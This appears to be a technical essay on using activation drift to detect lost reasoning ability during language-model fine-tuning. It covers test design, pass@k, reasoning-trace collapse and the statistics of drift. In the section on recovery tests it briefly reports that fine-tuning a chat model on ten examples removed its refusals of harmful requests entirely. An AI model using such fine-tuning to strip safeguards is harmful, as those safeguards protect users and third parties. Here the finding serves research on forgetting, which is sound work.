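# Can activation drift reveal lost reasoning ability during fine-tuning?

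## What is monitored and what counts as success

Activation drift is the change in a language model's internal state between the start of a training run and a later point. Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had, and the metrics developers usually watch may keep improving while this happens. One ability at risk is solving long problems in which each step depends on earlier ones. If drift reliably signaled such damage, a developer could stop the run early or return to an earlier version of the model.

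### Fine-tuning and activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which the next layer transforms. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) tested several activation monitors on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 28 layers and 1,024 numbers in each vector.

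Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, on new data or for a new reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. In the notation of *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), SFT minimises the average of −log π(y|x), where x is a prompt, y is the example answer and π(y|x) is the probability the model gives that answer. Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning has the model write its own answers and rewards each one, for instance with 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It minimises the average of −A(x,y) log π(y|x), where y is now the model's own answer and A is that answer's reward relative to other answers to the same prompt. This raises the probability of answers that score better than the others and lowers the probability of those that score worse.

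Training adjusts the model to reduce the training loss. Held-out loss is the average negative log probability per token on text that the developer keeps out of training. During a run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points. To measure drift, the developer also needs a probe set, which is a fixed collection of inputs kept out of training, and runs it through the starting model and every checkpoint. Because the inputs stay the same, any difference in the activations comes from the model. The developer can choose among several statistics to summarize that difference as one number.

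### How a falling loss can hide damage

All of a model's abilities share the same weights, but the training loss measures performance only on the new data. An update can therefore lower the loss while harming other abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some with SFT and some with RL, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. SFT bought its gains on the new task with substantial losses on the old ones, most sharply in the mathematics runs. RL reached similar gains and left the old scores almost where they were. (The six benchmarks mostly test common sense, factual knowledge, instruction-following and coding, so this is evidence about forgetting in general more than about long chains of reasoning.)

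Wang fine-tuned a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model's loss on unseen GSM8K problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while its loss on held-out general instruction data rose from 2.58 to 2.98. Someone monitoring only the new task would have judged the run a success. Wang had to raise the learning rate to eight times its base value to cause this much damage. At one, two and four times the base value, the loss on the general data ended at most 0.11 above that of a healthy run.

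*A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports experiments that froze parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings, the weights that turn the last layer's activations into token probabilities, and specifically in the embeddings of tokens that rarely occur in the new data. An activation monitor could miss this forgetting, because a change in the output embeddings can alter what a model writes without a matching change in the activations that feed them.

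Some fine-tuning runs are harmful, but forgetting appears to be milder in ordinary practice. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with their own earlier versions on 12 benchmarks, counting the questions that the earlier version got right and the later one got wrong. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and reasoning-focused training of base models brought large gains in mathematics and logic. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that developers can greatly reduce forgetting by mixing in data from the original training, and that text the model generates itself can be used when the original data is unavailable. Many of the runs a monitor checks will therefore have nothing wrong with them.

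### Lost and suppressed reasoning

"Complex reasoning" has no agreed definition, but it can be defined operationally as success on problems that need many dependent steps, where an error at one step spoils what follows. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently, it completes a five-step problem 95% of the time and a twenty-step problem 82% of the time. If the probability per step falls to 0.97, the figures become 86% and 54%. The same small decline per step lowers the success rate by 9 points on short problems and 27 on long ones, so a test made of short problems can miss most of the harm. Real steps are not independent and models sometimes catch their own errors, but the direction of the effect is still plausible.

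A fall in success can also come about because the model has stopped reasoning at length, with its competence more or less intact. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, took models that write out their reasoning before answering and applied SFT on chemistry answers that contained explanations but no such reasoning traces. In Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B the share of chemistry responses with a valid trace fell to 0%, while accuracy on chemistry climbed to 50–57%. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, Qwen3-8B ended with valid traces in 60% of responses and 80% accuracy overall, yet it was right in 98% of the responses that did have a valid trace. The last figure may flatter the model a little, since the problems on which it still reasoned could have been the easier ones. (Each measurement used 256 questions per dataset, with two training seeds.)

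A suppressed ability is one that no longer shows in ordinary use but returns after a prompt or brief retraining. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes models whose reasoning broke down after later training. Nudging them toward reasoning recovered some of the loss in one condition and little in another, which at first suggested lost competence. Twenty updates of retraining then closed nearly the whole gap, so the paper withdrew that interpretation. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between output and internal representation in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning on a subset of the grammar's rules soon stopped the models from producing the deleted rules, but their internal representation of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps.

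The distinction hardly matters to a user, because the problems go unsolved either way. Capability loss therefore covers both cases and means a fall in success on held-out tasks that the starting model could solve. But the distinction matters a good deal when monitoring activations, which might change little in a model that has already stopped reasoning.

### Three meanings of compression

Discussions of fine-tuning use the word "compression" for three things that are easy to run together:

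- shorter written reasoning, with fewer steps or tokens before the answer;
- activations that occupy fewer directions, so that most of their variation lies along a small number of axes;
- a shrinking set of problems that the model can solve.

Only the last of these is capability loss, and shorter reasoning does not always cause it. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that deleting a random 20% of the steps from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, then retraining Qwen3-8B on the rest, raised Qwen3-8B's score on the competition-mathematics test BeyondAIME by a relative 5%. Many of the deleted steps were evidently redundant. The same cut did far more harm with traces from gpt-oss-120b, so the effect of shortening depends on what the deleted steps contributed to the reasoning.

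A model's activations can also vary along fewer directions without the model solving fewer problems. The usual measure is effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry the variance in a set of activations. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank during the pretraining of two model families and found a long late phase in which it fell while accuracy on factual questions rose. It also fell in an 8-billion-parameter model during RL fine-tuning with automatically checkable rewards. On a set of competition problems, that model solved more than it had before this RL fine-tuning when allowed 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when allowed 256. The same drop in rank therefore accompanied a gain or a loss depending on the number of attempts allowed. Li and colleagues call their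 findings primarily correlational.

*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a language model on time series collapsed the effective rank of its activations on text but lowered it only moderately on time series. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model was forgetting language. That may well be right, but it infers a loss of ability from the geometry of the activations, and the results of Li and colleagues show why such an inference needs a separate test of the ability itself.

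### The case for watching activations

Activation statistics have an advantage over capability tests because they need only text. A reasoning test needs problems with known answers, and the model has to write out whole solutions before anyone can mark them. Activation statistics don't have this advantage over held-out loss, which also needs only text because, as Wang points out, the next token serves as the label.

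Measuring drift takes little compute because it needs only one pass over the probe set, so the developer can repeat it at every checkpoint. In Wang's experiments, a measurement on 256 short sequences took about 7 seconds, but measuring every 10 steps takes up about 7 of the 9 to 13 minutes of a 600-step run. Longer intervals would reduce that share. Generating written solutions to 256 hard problems would normally take much longer than a drift measurement.

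A more ambitious argument for monitoring activations is that it might reveal losses that benchmarks miss. Developers test what they have benchmarks for, and *CapTrack* (2026) found that most earlier studies of forgetting evaluate only a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in real use. Everything a model does depends on its activations, so damage to an ability that nobody thought to test might still change the activations. However, the damage may not show up if the probe set contains no text that requires that ability. And if no test of the ability exists, nobody can check whether an alarm about it was right.

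Unlike a single loss figure, activations might reveal the kind of change as well as its size. The best support comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It averaged the difference in activations before and after fine-tuning over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then translated that average back into words. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking, the words included "Culinary". An automated investigator with access to such clues identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. However, the traces reveal the subject of the training data, which the model's developer already knows, rather than which abilities have suffered.

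Finally, activations might change before performance does. *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) combined several measures of the shape of a model's activations into one index. It reports that the index rose about 4 to 5 epochs (passes through the training data) before performance dropped in two small sentence encoders, but the pattern was inconsistent in a third. The task was rating how similar two sentences are, which involves no multi-step reasoning, so early warning of lost reasoning ability is conceivable but not yet shown by this result.

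### Four criteria for a useful monitor

These claims can be tested by treating monitoring as a detection problem. An independent test determines which runs lose reasoning ability and which do not. The monitor has no access to the test results, and for each run it either raises an alarm at some checkpoint or raises none.

**Sensitivity** is the share of damaged runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. Sensitivity alone is not enough to judge a monitor, because one that always raises an alarm has perfect sensitivity.

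**False alarms** are alarms on undamaged runs, and they can outnumber true alarms when damage is uncommon. Suppose 10 of 200 runs lose ability, and a monitor flags 9 of them along with a tenth of the 190 healthy runs. That makes 9 true alarms and 19 false ones.

The standard definition of **lead time** in sensor monitoring is the time of the event minus the time of the alarm (*React or Predict?*, 2026), so a positive value means the alarm came first. In fine-tuning, the event is when a comparison measure, such as held-out loss or a reasoning test score, crosses its own threshold. Making a monitor more sensitive can lengthen its lead time but also cause more false alarms, so comparisons are fair only at equal false-alarm rates. *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), a weather-warning study, sets every detector to the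 same expected time to a false alarm before comparing lead times.

**Added information** is what the monitor contributes beyond measures that are easier to compute, such as held-out loss and output KL. Output KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions of the starting and fine-tuned models, which Shenfeld and colleagues measured using only data from the new task. If drift cannot distinguish a damaged run from an undamaged one with the same held-out loss and output KL, it may still help explain a failure, but it adds nothing to detecting one.

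The table uses made-up numbers for a single run to show how these criteria conflict. The starting model solves 62% of a set of long problems.

| Checkpoint | Training loss | Held-out loss | Drift | Long problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.50 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 2.51 | 0.10 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 2.53 | 0.15 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 2.66 | 0.20 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 2.74 | 0.25 | 41% |

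Training loss improves throughout. Ability holds for three checkpoints and drops at the fourth, where held-out loss also makes its first large jump. A drift threshold of 0.15 triggers the alarm at checkpoint 3, one checkpoint before both changes, while a threshold of 0.25 triggers it at checkpoint 5, one checkpoint after them. Drift grows by 0.05 at every checkpoint, including the fourth, so the apparent early warning comes entirely from the choice of threshold. Whether 0.15 is a good threshold depends on other runs. The alarm at checkpoint 3 was informative if healthy runs usually stay below 0.15, but if they exceed it as often as runs that lose ability, the monitor was only measuring how long the model had been training.

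## Measuring loss of complex reasoning on held-out tasks

In the invented run at the end of the last section, we judged whether an alarm was early or late by the share of long problems the model solved. We need a similar test to judge real monitors. Held-out loss can't be that test because it is one of the monitors being compared. The test must use problems that the model works through and answers, and a poor choice of problems can make a monitor look much better or worse than it is.

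### Choosing the problems

Problem difficulty matters most. In the earlier example, a fall in the success rate per step from 0.99 to 0.97 reduced accuracy more on twenty-step problems than on five-step ones. The drop peaks at about 39 points near 54 steps. At 200 steps it is only 13 points, because the starting model solves only 13% of such problems. Very hard problems are therefore almost as poor at revealing damage as easy ones. A sensible test covers a range of lengths, reports each range separately, and puts most of its problems where the starting model succeeds about half the time.

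In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a graded set of tasks. They generated logic puzzles at three levels of difficulty, some with many simultaneous constraints and others with long chains of deduction. They added competition mathematics and, as a useful control, a factual task that needs little reasoning. If performance on the factual task falls as far as performance on the puzzles, the damage isn't specific to reasoning.

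A training method can appear to help on easy problems but not on hard ones. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (*What pass@k Cannot Measure*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems using GRPO, an RL method that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty. On levels 1 and 2, the trained model beat its starting model by about 3 points in all three runs. On levels 4 and 5, it showed no detectable gain, and its measured accuracy was slightly lower.

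Tests with short answers take less compute but can miss a loss confined to long reasoning. Fine-tuning can leave scores on one-token multiple-choice questions almost intact while sharply lowering scores on competition mathematics, especially on the harder problems. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest one reason. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the correct answer from a model's activations before the model wrote anything. Across seven related 7-billion-parameter models, the largest gain over the base model on the hardest true-or-false constraint puzzles was 30 points for written answers but only 2 points for the probe. Most of what later training had added appeared only once the model wrote out its reasoning. These are gains rather than losses, and a probe differs from a multiple-choice test, but questions that require an immediate answer probably miss much of the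 same ability.

The problems should also come from outside the training domain, because new learning can hide a loss of reasoning ability on problems inside it. For example, a model fine-tuned on chemistry may reason worse but still score higher on chemistry problems because it knows more chemistry. A second set from inside the domain is still useful for examining the form of the answers, as the study of reasoning traces below illustrates.

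Measuring capability loss as failure on tasks the starting model could solve requires two sets of answers from that model, one to select the problems and a fresh one to measure its baseline score. If the same answers are used for both, an unchanged model can appear to have lost ability. Suppose the starting model has a 60% chance of solving each problem. Its score on the problems it solved in the first run is 100% by definition, but an unchanged model would score about 60% on them in the next run, which looks like a loss of 40 points.

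### Fixed settings, pass@1 and pass@k

A model's score depends on how its answers are sampled. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which makes the test repeatable but gives only one solution path per problem. The temperature, prompt, token limit and answer checker must stay the same across checkpoints, because changing any of them can change the score even when the model's ability hasn't changed.

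With random sampling, the developer can draw several answers to each problem. The average success rate of a single answer is pass@1. The probability that at least one of k answers is correct is pass@k. If one answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

To estimate pass@k, the developer draws n answers to each problem, counts the c correct ones, and computes 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820 = 0.45. The developer then averages this value over all problems.

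The two measures respond to different kinds of loss. If p falls from 0.60 to 0.30 on a problem, pass@1 halves, while pass@16 drops only from almost exactly 1 to 0.997. A user who asks only once would notice the change. Pass@1 can also rise while pass@k falls at larger k. *ProxyThinker* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with a version further trained for reasoning. The trained version led for k up to 4 and fell behind at larger k, so it had become more dependable on some problems and had lost the occasional success on others.

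Pass@k can also saturate at large k. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), a group of 32-billion-parameter models all converged to 93.3% on the competition set AIME24 and 99.2% on the hardest level of MATH-500 as k grew, so pass@k could not distinguish between checkpoints at that ceiling. Guessing also makes pass@k less informative. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, so pass@k is meaningful only where a correct answer is hard to guess.

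Rath and colleagues point out that pass@k depends only on p. Even well below the ceiling, a model that has narrowed from five ways of solving a problem to one will keep the same pass@k if its overall success rate stays the same. They found a case of this on GSM8K when they compared the same model trained with GRPO and with SFT on its own shortest correct answers. Correct solutions after GRPO were about 15% less varied in wording than those after SFT, yet pass@32 was 97% for both. Whether such narrowing counts as damage is debatable, but by the definition used here it doesn't, as long as the model still solves the problems.

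For a user who needs dependable answers, pass^k, the probability that all k answers are correct, may be more relevant than pass@k. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) measured both on 180 logic, mathematics and science problems. As k went from 1 to 16, the base model's pass@k rose from 0.657 to 0.911 and its pass^k fell from 0.657 to 0.139. On another set of reasoning problems, 4-billion-parameter models trained on full solutions reached a pass^4 of 0.409, compared with 0.126 for models trained only on final answers.

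Pass@1 on hard problems is the natural main measure for judging a monitor, because it is closest to what a user experiences. If pass@1 falls, pass@k with a moderate k, perhaps 8 or 16, helps to interpret the drop.

### Reasoning-trace collapse

When a model marks off its reasoning trace from its final answer, it is easy to count how often it has stopped reasoning. Twist and colleagues, whose chemistry experiments the last section introduced, call a trace valid if it is complete, non-empty and separable from the answer. They sort the rest into empty traces (markers with nothing between them), missing traces and truncated traces (started but never finished).

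Overall accuracy then splits into two parts:

accuracy = v × a + (1 − v) × b,

where v is the share of responses with a valid trace, a is the accuracy among those responses, and b is the accuracy among the others. Take an invented model that reasons in 98% of its responses before fine-tuning and in 40% afterwards:

- before: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.793
- after: 0.40 × 0.78 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.582

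Accuracy falls by 21 points, to 58%. If only the share of valid traces had changed, accuracy would have been 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.590, so about 20 of the 21 points come from the model reasoning less often and under 1 point from it reasoning worse. Someone who saw only the overall score could have concluded that the model had become bad at the problems.

Twist and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions for three epochs. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their training data had no reasoning traces. Two common ways to format such data are to put an empty trace before the answer and to omit the trace. The table shows how this choice affected accuracy on GSM8K, which none of the models trained on. All values are percentages, and most of the 95% margins of error after training are between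 4 and 9 points.

| Model | Training format | Accuracy | Valid traces | Accuracy given a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | before training | 95.3 | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| | empty trace (default) | 79.5 | 60.2 | 98.4 |
| | no trace | 96.3 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | before training | 96.5 | 99.6 | 96.9 |
| | empty trace | 74.8 | 79.7 | 93.9 |
| | no trace (default) | 41.4 | 44.9 | 92.2 |
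| Llama-R1-8B | before training | 85.9 | 93.8 | 89.2 |
| | empty trace | 70.1 | 100.0 | 70.1 |
| | no trace (default) | 69.9 | 58.6 | 76.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | before training | 94.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 |
| | empty trace | 93.0 | 99.8 | 93.2 |
| | no trace (default) | 92.4 | 99.4 | 92.5 |

Olmo-3-7B is the clearest case of collapse. In its default format, it solved fewer than half as many problems as before fine-tuning, but it was still right in 92% of the responses where it finished its reasoning. Nemotron-7B hardly changed on GSM8K, although the same training had eliminated its reasoning traces on chemistry.

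Qwen3-8B's invalid traces were either empty (about 22% of all responses) or truncated (18%). Olmo-3-7B's invalid traces on GSM8K were all truncated, and multiplying its share of valid traces by its accuracy on those traces gives its overall accuracy, so truncated responses evidently scored zero. If the same holds for Qwen3-8B, its responses with empty traces must have been right about 93% of the time. Truncation would then account for nearly all of the 16-point fall in accuracy, and skipping the reasoning would have had almost no effect. GSM8K is probably too easy for this model to show how much losing reasoning lowers accuracy, which is another argument for using harder problems.

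Llama-R1-8B was damaged in a way that counting reasoning traces would not detect. With the empty-trace format, every response on GSM8K had a valid trace, but accuracy still fell by 16 points.

Accuracy given a valid trace can rise just because the trained model produces valid traces mainly on easier problems. That bias is small for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, where accuracy given a valid trace was already 97% before training, but it could be larger on chemistry. Olmo-3-7B's overall chemistry accuracy fell from 24% to 20% in its default format, while its accuracy given a valid trace rose from 29% to 34%. The model may have learned some chemistry, or it may have kept finishing its reasoning mainly on the easier questions. Comparing the two checkpoints only on problems where both produced a valid trace would help distinguish these explanations.

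Twist and colleagues tested three remedies. Two keep the empty trace in the data but exclude it from the training loss, so the model isn't trained to write empty traces. One of these two also excludes the prompt. The third adds reasoning traces written by GPT-5-mini to about 90% of the examples.

For Qwen3-8B, all three remedies kept GSM8K accuracy at about 97% and the share of valid traces above 99%. With the two exclusion methods, however, the model scored only 43% and 45% on chemistry, the new task, compared with 54% after ordinary training in its default format. For Llama-R1-8B, the remedies restored the traces on GSM8K but not the accuracy, which was 86% before training and ended between 68% and 78%. A developer who checked only for traces would have missed this loss. Olmo-3-7B did worst with the GPT-5-mini traces, finishing its reasoning on only 22% of GSM8K problems.

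Several checks support the main finding. Qwen3-14B lost its chemistry traces in the same way, though in a single run. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but weakened learning of the new task. When Twist and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics or code instead, traces often disappeared fastest in the domain of the training data. They also had GPT-5-mini grade surviving GSM8K traces, 100 from before training and 100 from after it. It judged 94% of the first group and 92% of the second correct. These checks do not establish that the traces caused the correct answers.

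A drop in the share of valid traces can help explain a capability loss, but it should not be enough to label a run as damaged. Qwen3-8B lost valid traces on chemistry, but its accuracy there rose, so it did not lose capability on that task. The lost traces are still a good reason to test other tasks more carefully.

### Testing whether an ability is destroyed or suppressed

Once accuracy has fallen, the easiest way for the developer to try to restore the ability is with a prompt, such as one that asks for step-by-step work or supplies the first words of a reasoning trace. If accuracy recovers, the ability was only suppressed. If it doesn't, the ability isn't necessarily gone, since brief retraining may still restore it where prompting failed, as in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*.

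The next step is to draw more samples. If pass@1 has fallen but pass@16 still matches the starting model's, the model can still reach the solutions but does so less often. The comparison has to include the starting model. On the hard MATH-500 problems, the starting model scored higher than Rath and colleagues' GRPO and SFT models at every k. The SFT versions were 3 to 3.5 points below it for k up to 4, a statistically clear loss. The GRPO model beat the SFT versions at pass@1 and pass@2, which would look like a gain in ability, rather than a smaller loss, without the starting model's scores.

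Brief retraining is the most powerful of these tests and the hardest to interpret. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used it on a model that had been trained on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught to answer questions about them. They then trained the model on questions about 20,000 new people, and within 150 steps its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They retrained a copy of each checkpoint for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final model. An invented person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so the model must have kept the facts and only stopped producing them as answers. The paper calls this spurious forgetting.

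In one reported experiment on a real model, fine-tuning LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples for ten epochs cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%.

Later work supports the claim but limits it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked old facts it had answered correctly. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly returned while training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products, recall never came back by itself, although editing the weights restored most of it. The edit didn't remove the slow decline, which appears to be lasting. Luo and colleagues found a time limit on recovery in a small transformer trained on English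 and French and then on English only. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps. It recovered French immediately if they put French back into the training data early, but relearning became much weaker after roughly 100 steps.

An ability can be suppressed at one checkpoint and largely gone at a later one, so recovery tests are needed at several points in the run. Accuracy can also drop and return without any intervention. A developer who treats the first drop as lasting damage may credit a monitor with predicting a loss that soon reversed. It is safer to count a drop only if it persists over several checkpoints.

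These experiments concern facts, refusals and languages, and their logic applies only partly to reasoning. Retraining a model on half of a set of birthdays doesn't teach it the other half, but practice on some algebra problems can teach it to solve others, so a model that recovers after retraining might have relearned the skill rather than kept it. One control is to give the starting model the same retraining, which shows how much the extra practice adds by itself. Another is to retrain a comparable model that never had the ability. If that model needs 2,000 updates to reach a level the damaged model regains in 20, the damaged model had kept most of what it needed.

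The choice of retraining data also affects recovery. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studied models trained to forget particular information. Retraining on text about the same people or things in a different format didn't bring the information back, but retraining on text in the same format about other people or things did. So a failed recovery may mean only that the retraining data had the wrong format.

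### Sampling error and paired comparison

Suppose the starting model and a checkpoint each solve about 60% of 200 problems. If the developer treats the two scores as independent, the 95% margin on their difference is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.096,

or about 9.6 points. A real loss of 5 points would disappear in the noise.

Both scores come from the same problems, though, and a paired comparison uses that. It counts only the problems whose outcome changed. If the checkpoint newly fails 10% of the problems and newly solves 5%, the net fall is 5 points and the margin is

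1.96 × √((0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²)/200) ≈ 0.053.

Pairing almost halves the margin of error, but the interval still just includes zero. With the same proportions, about 230 problems would bring the margin below 5 points, compared with about 740 without pairing. Even with pairing, the developer would need roughly 470 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss.

Pairing helps only if the same problems tend to come out the same way each time. If the model with a 60% chance of solving every problem answers each one once per checkpoint, 24% of the problems will be newly failed and 24% newly solved even with no change in ability, and the paired margin is again 9.6 points. Drawing 16 answers per problem at each checkpoint and comparing the averages cuts the margin to 2.4 points. Real test sets mix problems that a model nearly always solves with others that it solves now and then, so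 adding problems and adding answers per problem are both useful. However, repeated answers to one problem aren't independent evidence about other problems. Rath and colleagues accounted for this with a clustered bootstrap, in which they repeatedly drew 100 problems at random from their 100, with repeats allowed, and kept all the results for each problem drawn.

A run may have lost reasoning ability even if the measured difference isn't statistically significant. In their GSM8K comparison, with 100 problems and 32 answers to each, Rath and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect a difference of about 2 points in pass@1 but could have missed differences of 2 to 3 points in pass@8 or pass@32. It is better to decide beforehand on the smallest loss that matters, say 5 points. A run then counts as damaged if the interval for its change in score lies wholly below zero and the estimated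 loss is at least 5 points, and as undamaged if the interval rules out a loss of 5 points. The remaining runs are undecided, and assigning them to either group would make any monitor look worse than it is.

Frequent testing makes a false alarm more likely. A developer might compare 20 checkpoints of a healthy run with the starting model, with each comparison having a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall by luck. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such fall would be 40%. They aren't independent, because they share the starting model's results and neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, but requiring a fall to persist is a sensible precaution here too.

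These margins cover uncertainty about only one trained model. They are enough to label a run, but a claim about a training method needs several runs. Twist and colleagues compared two runs of each setting for two of their models, and the final share of valid traces differed by up to 6.6 points between the two runs.

### Contamination, answer formats and cost

GSM8K and MATH-500 have been public for years, so a model may have seen their problems in pretraining. Comparing a checkpoint with its own starting model only partly corrects for this. Both saw the same pretraining data, but a fall in score could still mean that the checkpoint has forgotten memorised answers while reasoning as well as before. Overlap between the test problems and the fine-tuning data can hide a real loss of reasoning. Freshly generated puzzles, like those of Zhang and colleagues, avoid both problems. A test set also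 stops being held out once the developer uses it to choose a stopping point or set the monitor's alarm threshold, so the final comparison needs problems that weren't used for either choice.

Fine-tuning often changes how a model presents its answers, so a strict checker may mark correct answers wrong. Twist and colleagues asked for answers in a set form but accepted other common forms. Rath and colleagues stripped out formatting and compared numbers as exact fractions. They also confirmed that GRPO's gain on GSM8K didn't come from fewer unreadable or cut-off answers. A developer can read a sample of the answers marked wrong from both the starting model and the checkpoint. If many of the checkpoint's answers in that sample are correct, the drop in score comes from the checker rather than from lost reasoning ability.

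Unfinished answers need a separate count because they have two different causes. Olmo-3-7B left about 42% of its chemistry responses unfinished in one of its default-format runs, almost always because it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. On GSM8K it left 55% unfinished but almost never reached the limit, stopping in the middle of its reasoning instead. A higher limit might let it finish some of the chemistry answers but would not help on GSM8K.

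Long answers also make this kind of test computationally demanding. Sampling 16 answers to each of 200 problems, at 8,000 tokens per answer, takes 25.6 million tokens for one checkpoint and 512 million for twenty. Twist and colleagues used small test sets and one answer per problem, but each run, including its 20 rounds of testing, still occupied an H200 GPU for about a day. A developer can reduce the computation by testing every checkpoint with a few answers per problem and saving the full set of samples and the recovery tests for the starting model, the final model and the checkpoints around any apparent fall in performance. This schedule should not depend on the monitor's alarms, because if the developer tests closely only where the monitor has raised one, the losses it missed will mostly go unrecorded and its sensitivity will be overestimated.

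## Computing activation statistics

A reasoning test shows which checkpoints have lost ability. To find out whether activation drift would identify the same checkpoints, the developer has to reduce tens of millions of activation values to a few numbers. One seemingly minor choice in this process changes a common statistic almost three-hundredfold, even on a model that has not been fine-tuned.

The procedure has four steps:

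1. Choose the probe text and convert it to tokens once.
2. Run it through the starting model and keep the activations at the chosen layers and token positions, leaving out padding.
3. Normalise and centre the activations, compute the statistics, and store whatever later comparisons will need.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with identical settings at each checkpoint and compare the results with the stored ones.

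### Choosing the probe text

Wang used 256 passages of general instruction data, kept them out of every training set and reused the same tokens at every measurement. General text like this requires a little of many abilities but not much of any one.

Problem prompts are more closely related to reasoning ability, but the model has done little reasoning by the end of a prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit of later training appeared only once the model wrote out its solution, so a probe set containing only prompts could miss much of the damage.

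Reasoning traces avoid this. The developer has the starting model solve a set of problems, keeps the correct solutions, and runs each prompt and solution through every checkpoint as fixed text. The activations then come from the middle of a long solution, and each token can be compared with the same token in the starting model. However, the fixed text gives a damaged checkpoint correct earlier steps at every point. If it had generated its own solution, it might have made a mistake at step five and never reached the later steps. A model that has stopped writing traces might also still process old ones much as before.

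The alternative is to measure each checkpoint on its own output. This picks up changes in what the model writes, but the text and the model now change together. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Feature Drift*, which tested how well a tool fitted to a base model's activations worked on its chat version. They ran the base model on ordinary text and on chat text, then ran the chat model on chat text. Switching the text raised the tool's error by about 5%, and switching the model added another 2–3%. If text alone can have the larger effect, drift measured on a model's own output could come mostly from a new writing style.

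The same design works during fine-tuning. The developer first compares the starting model's activations on its own answers with those on the checkpoint's answers, which measures the effect of the text. Comparing both models' activations on the checkpoint's answers then measures the effect of the model. Sampling adds noise to the first comparison because even an unchanged model writes different answers each time. The developer can measure that noise by comparing the starting model's activations on two sets of its own answers.

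### Layers, tokens and stored values

Drift usually differs between layers, so the choice of layer affects how large the drift looks. Wang measured layer 14 of 28 and the last layer. The result for the last layer also depends on whether the software returns activations before or after the model's final normalisation. Wang used the values after normalisation.

Passages differ in length, so software pads the short ones with extra tokens to process them together. Wang's passages take up 65,536 positions, but only about 31,000 hold text. Without a mask to remove the padding, more than half of the activations would come from it. Padding vectors probably resemble one another, so including them would make the text's activations look more alike than they are.

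The number of tokens also limits the effective rank, because N vectors can vary along at most N − 1 directions after centring. Averaging each passage into one vector would leave 256 vectors and cap the effective rank at 255, even though the layer has 1,024 dimensions.

The developer can average over all tokens at once, or within each passage and then across passages. Suppose a 20-token passage has a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 with its earlier activations, and a 180-token passage has a mean of 0.99. The first method gives 0.981 and the second gives 0.945. Either method is valid, but switching between them halfway through a run would change the average in a way that looks like drift.

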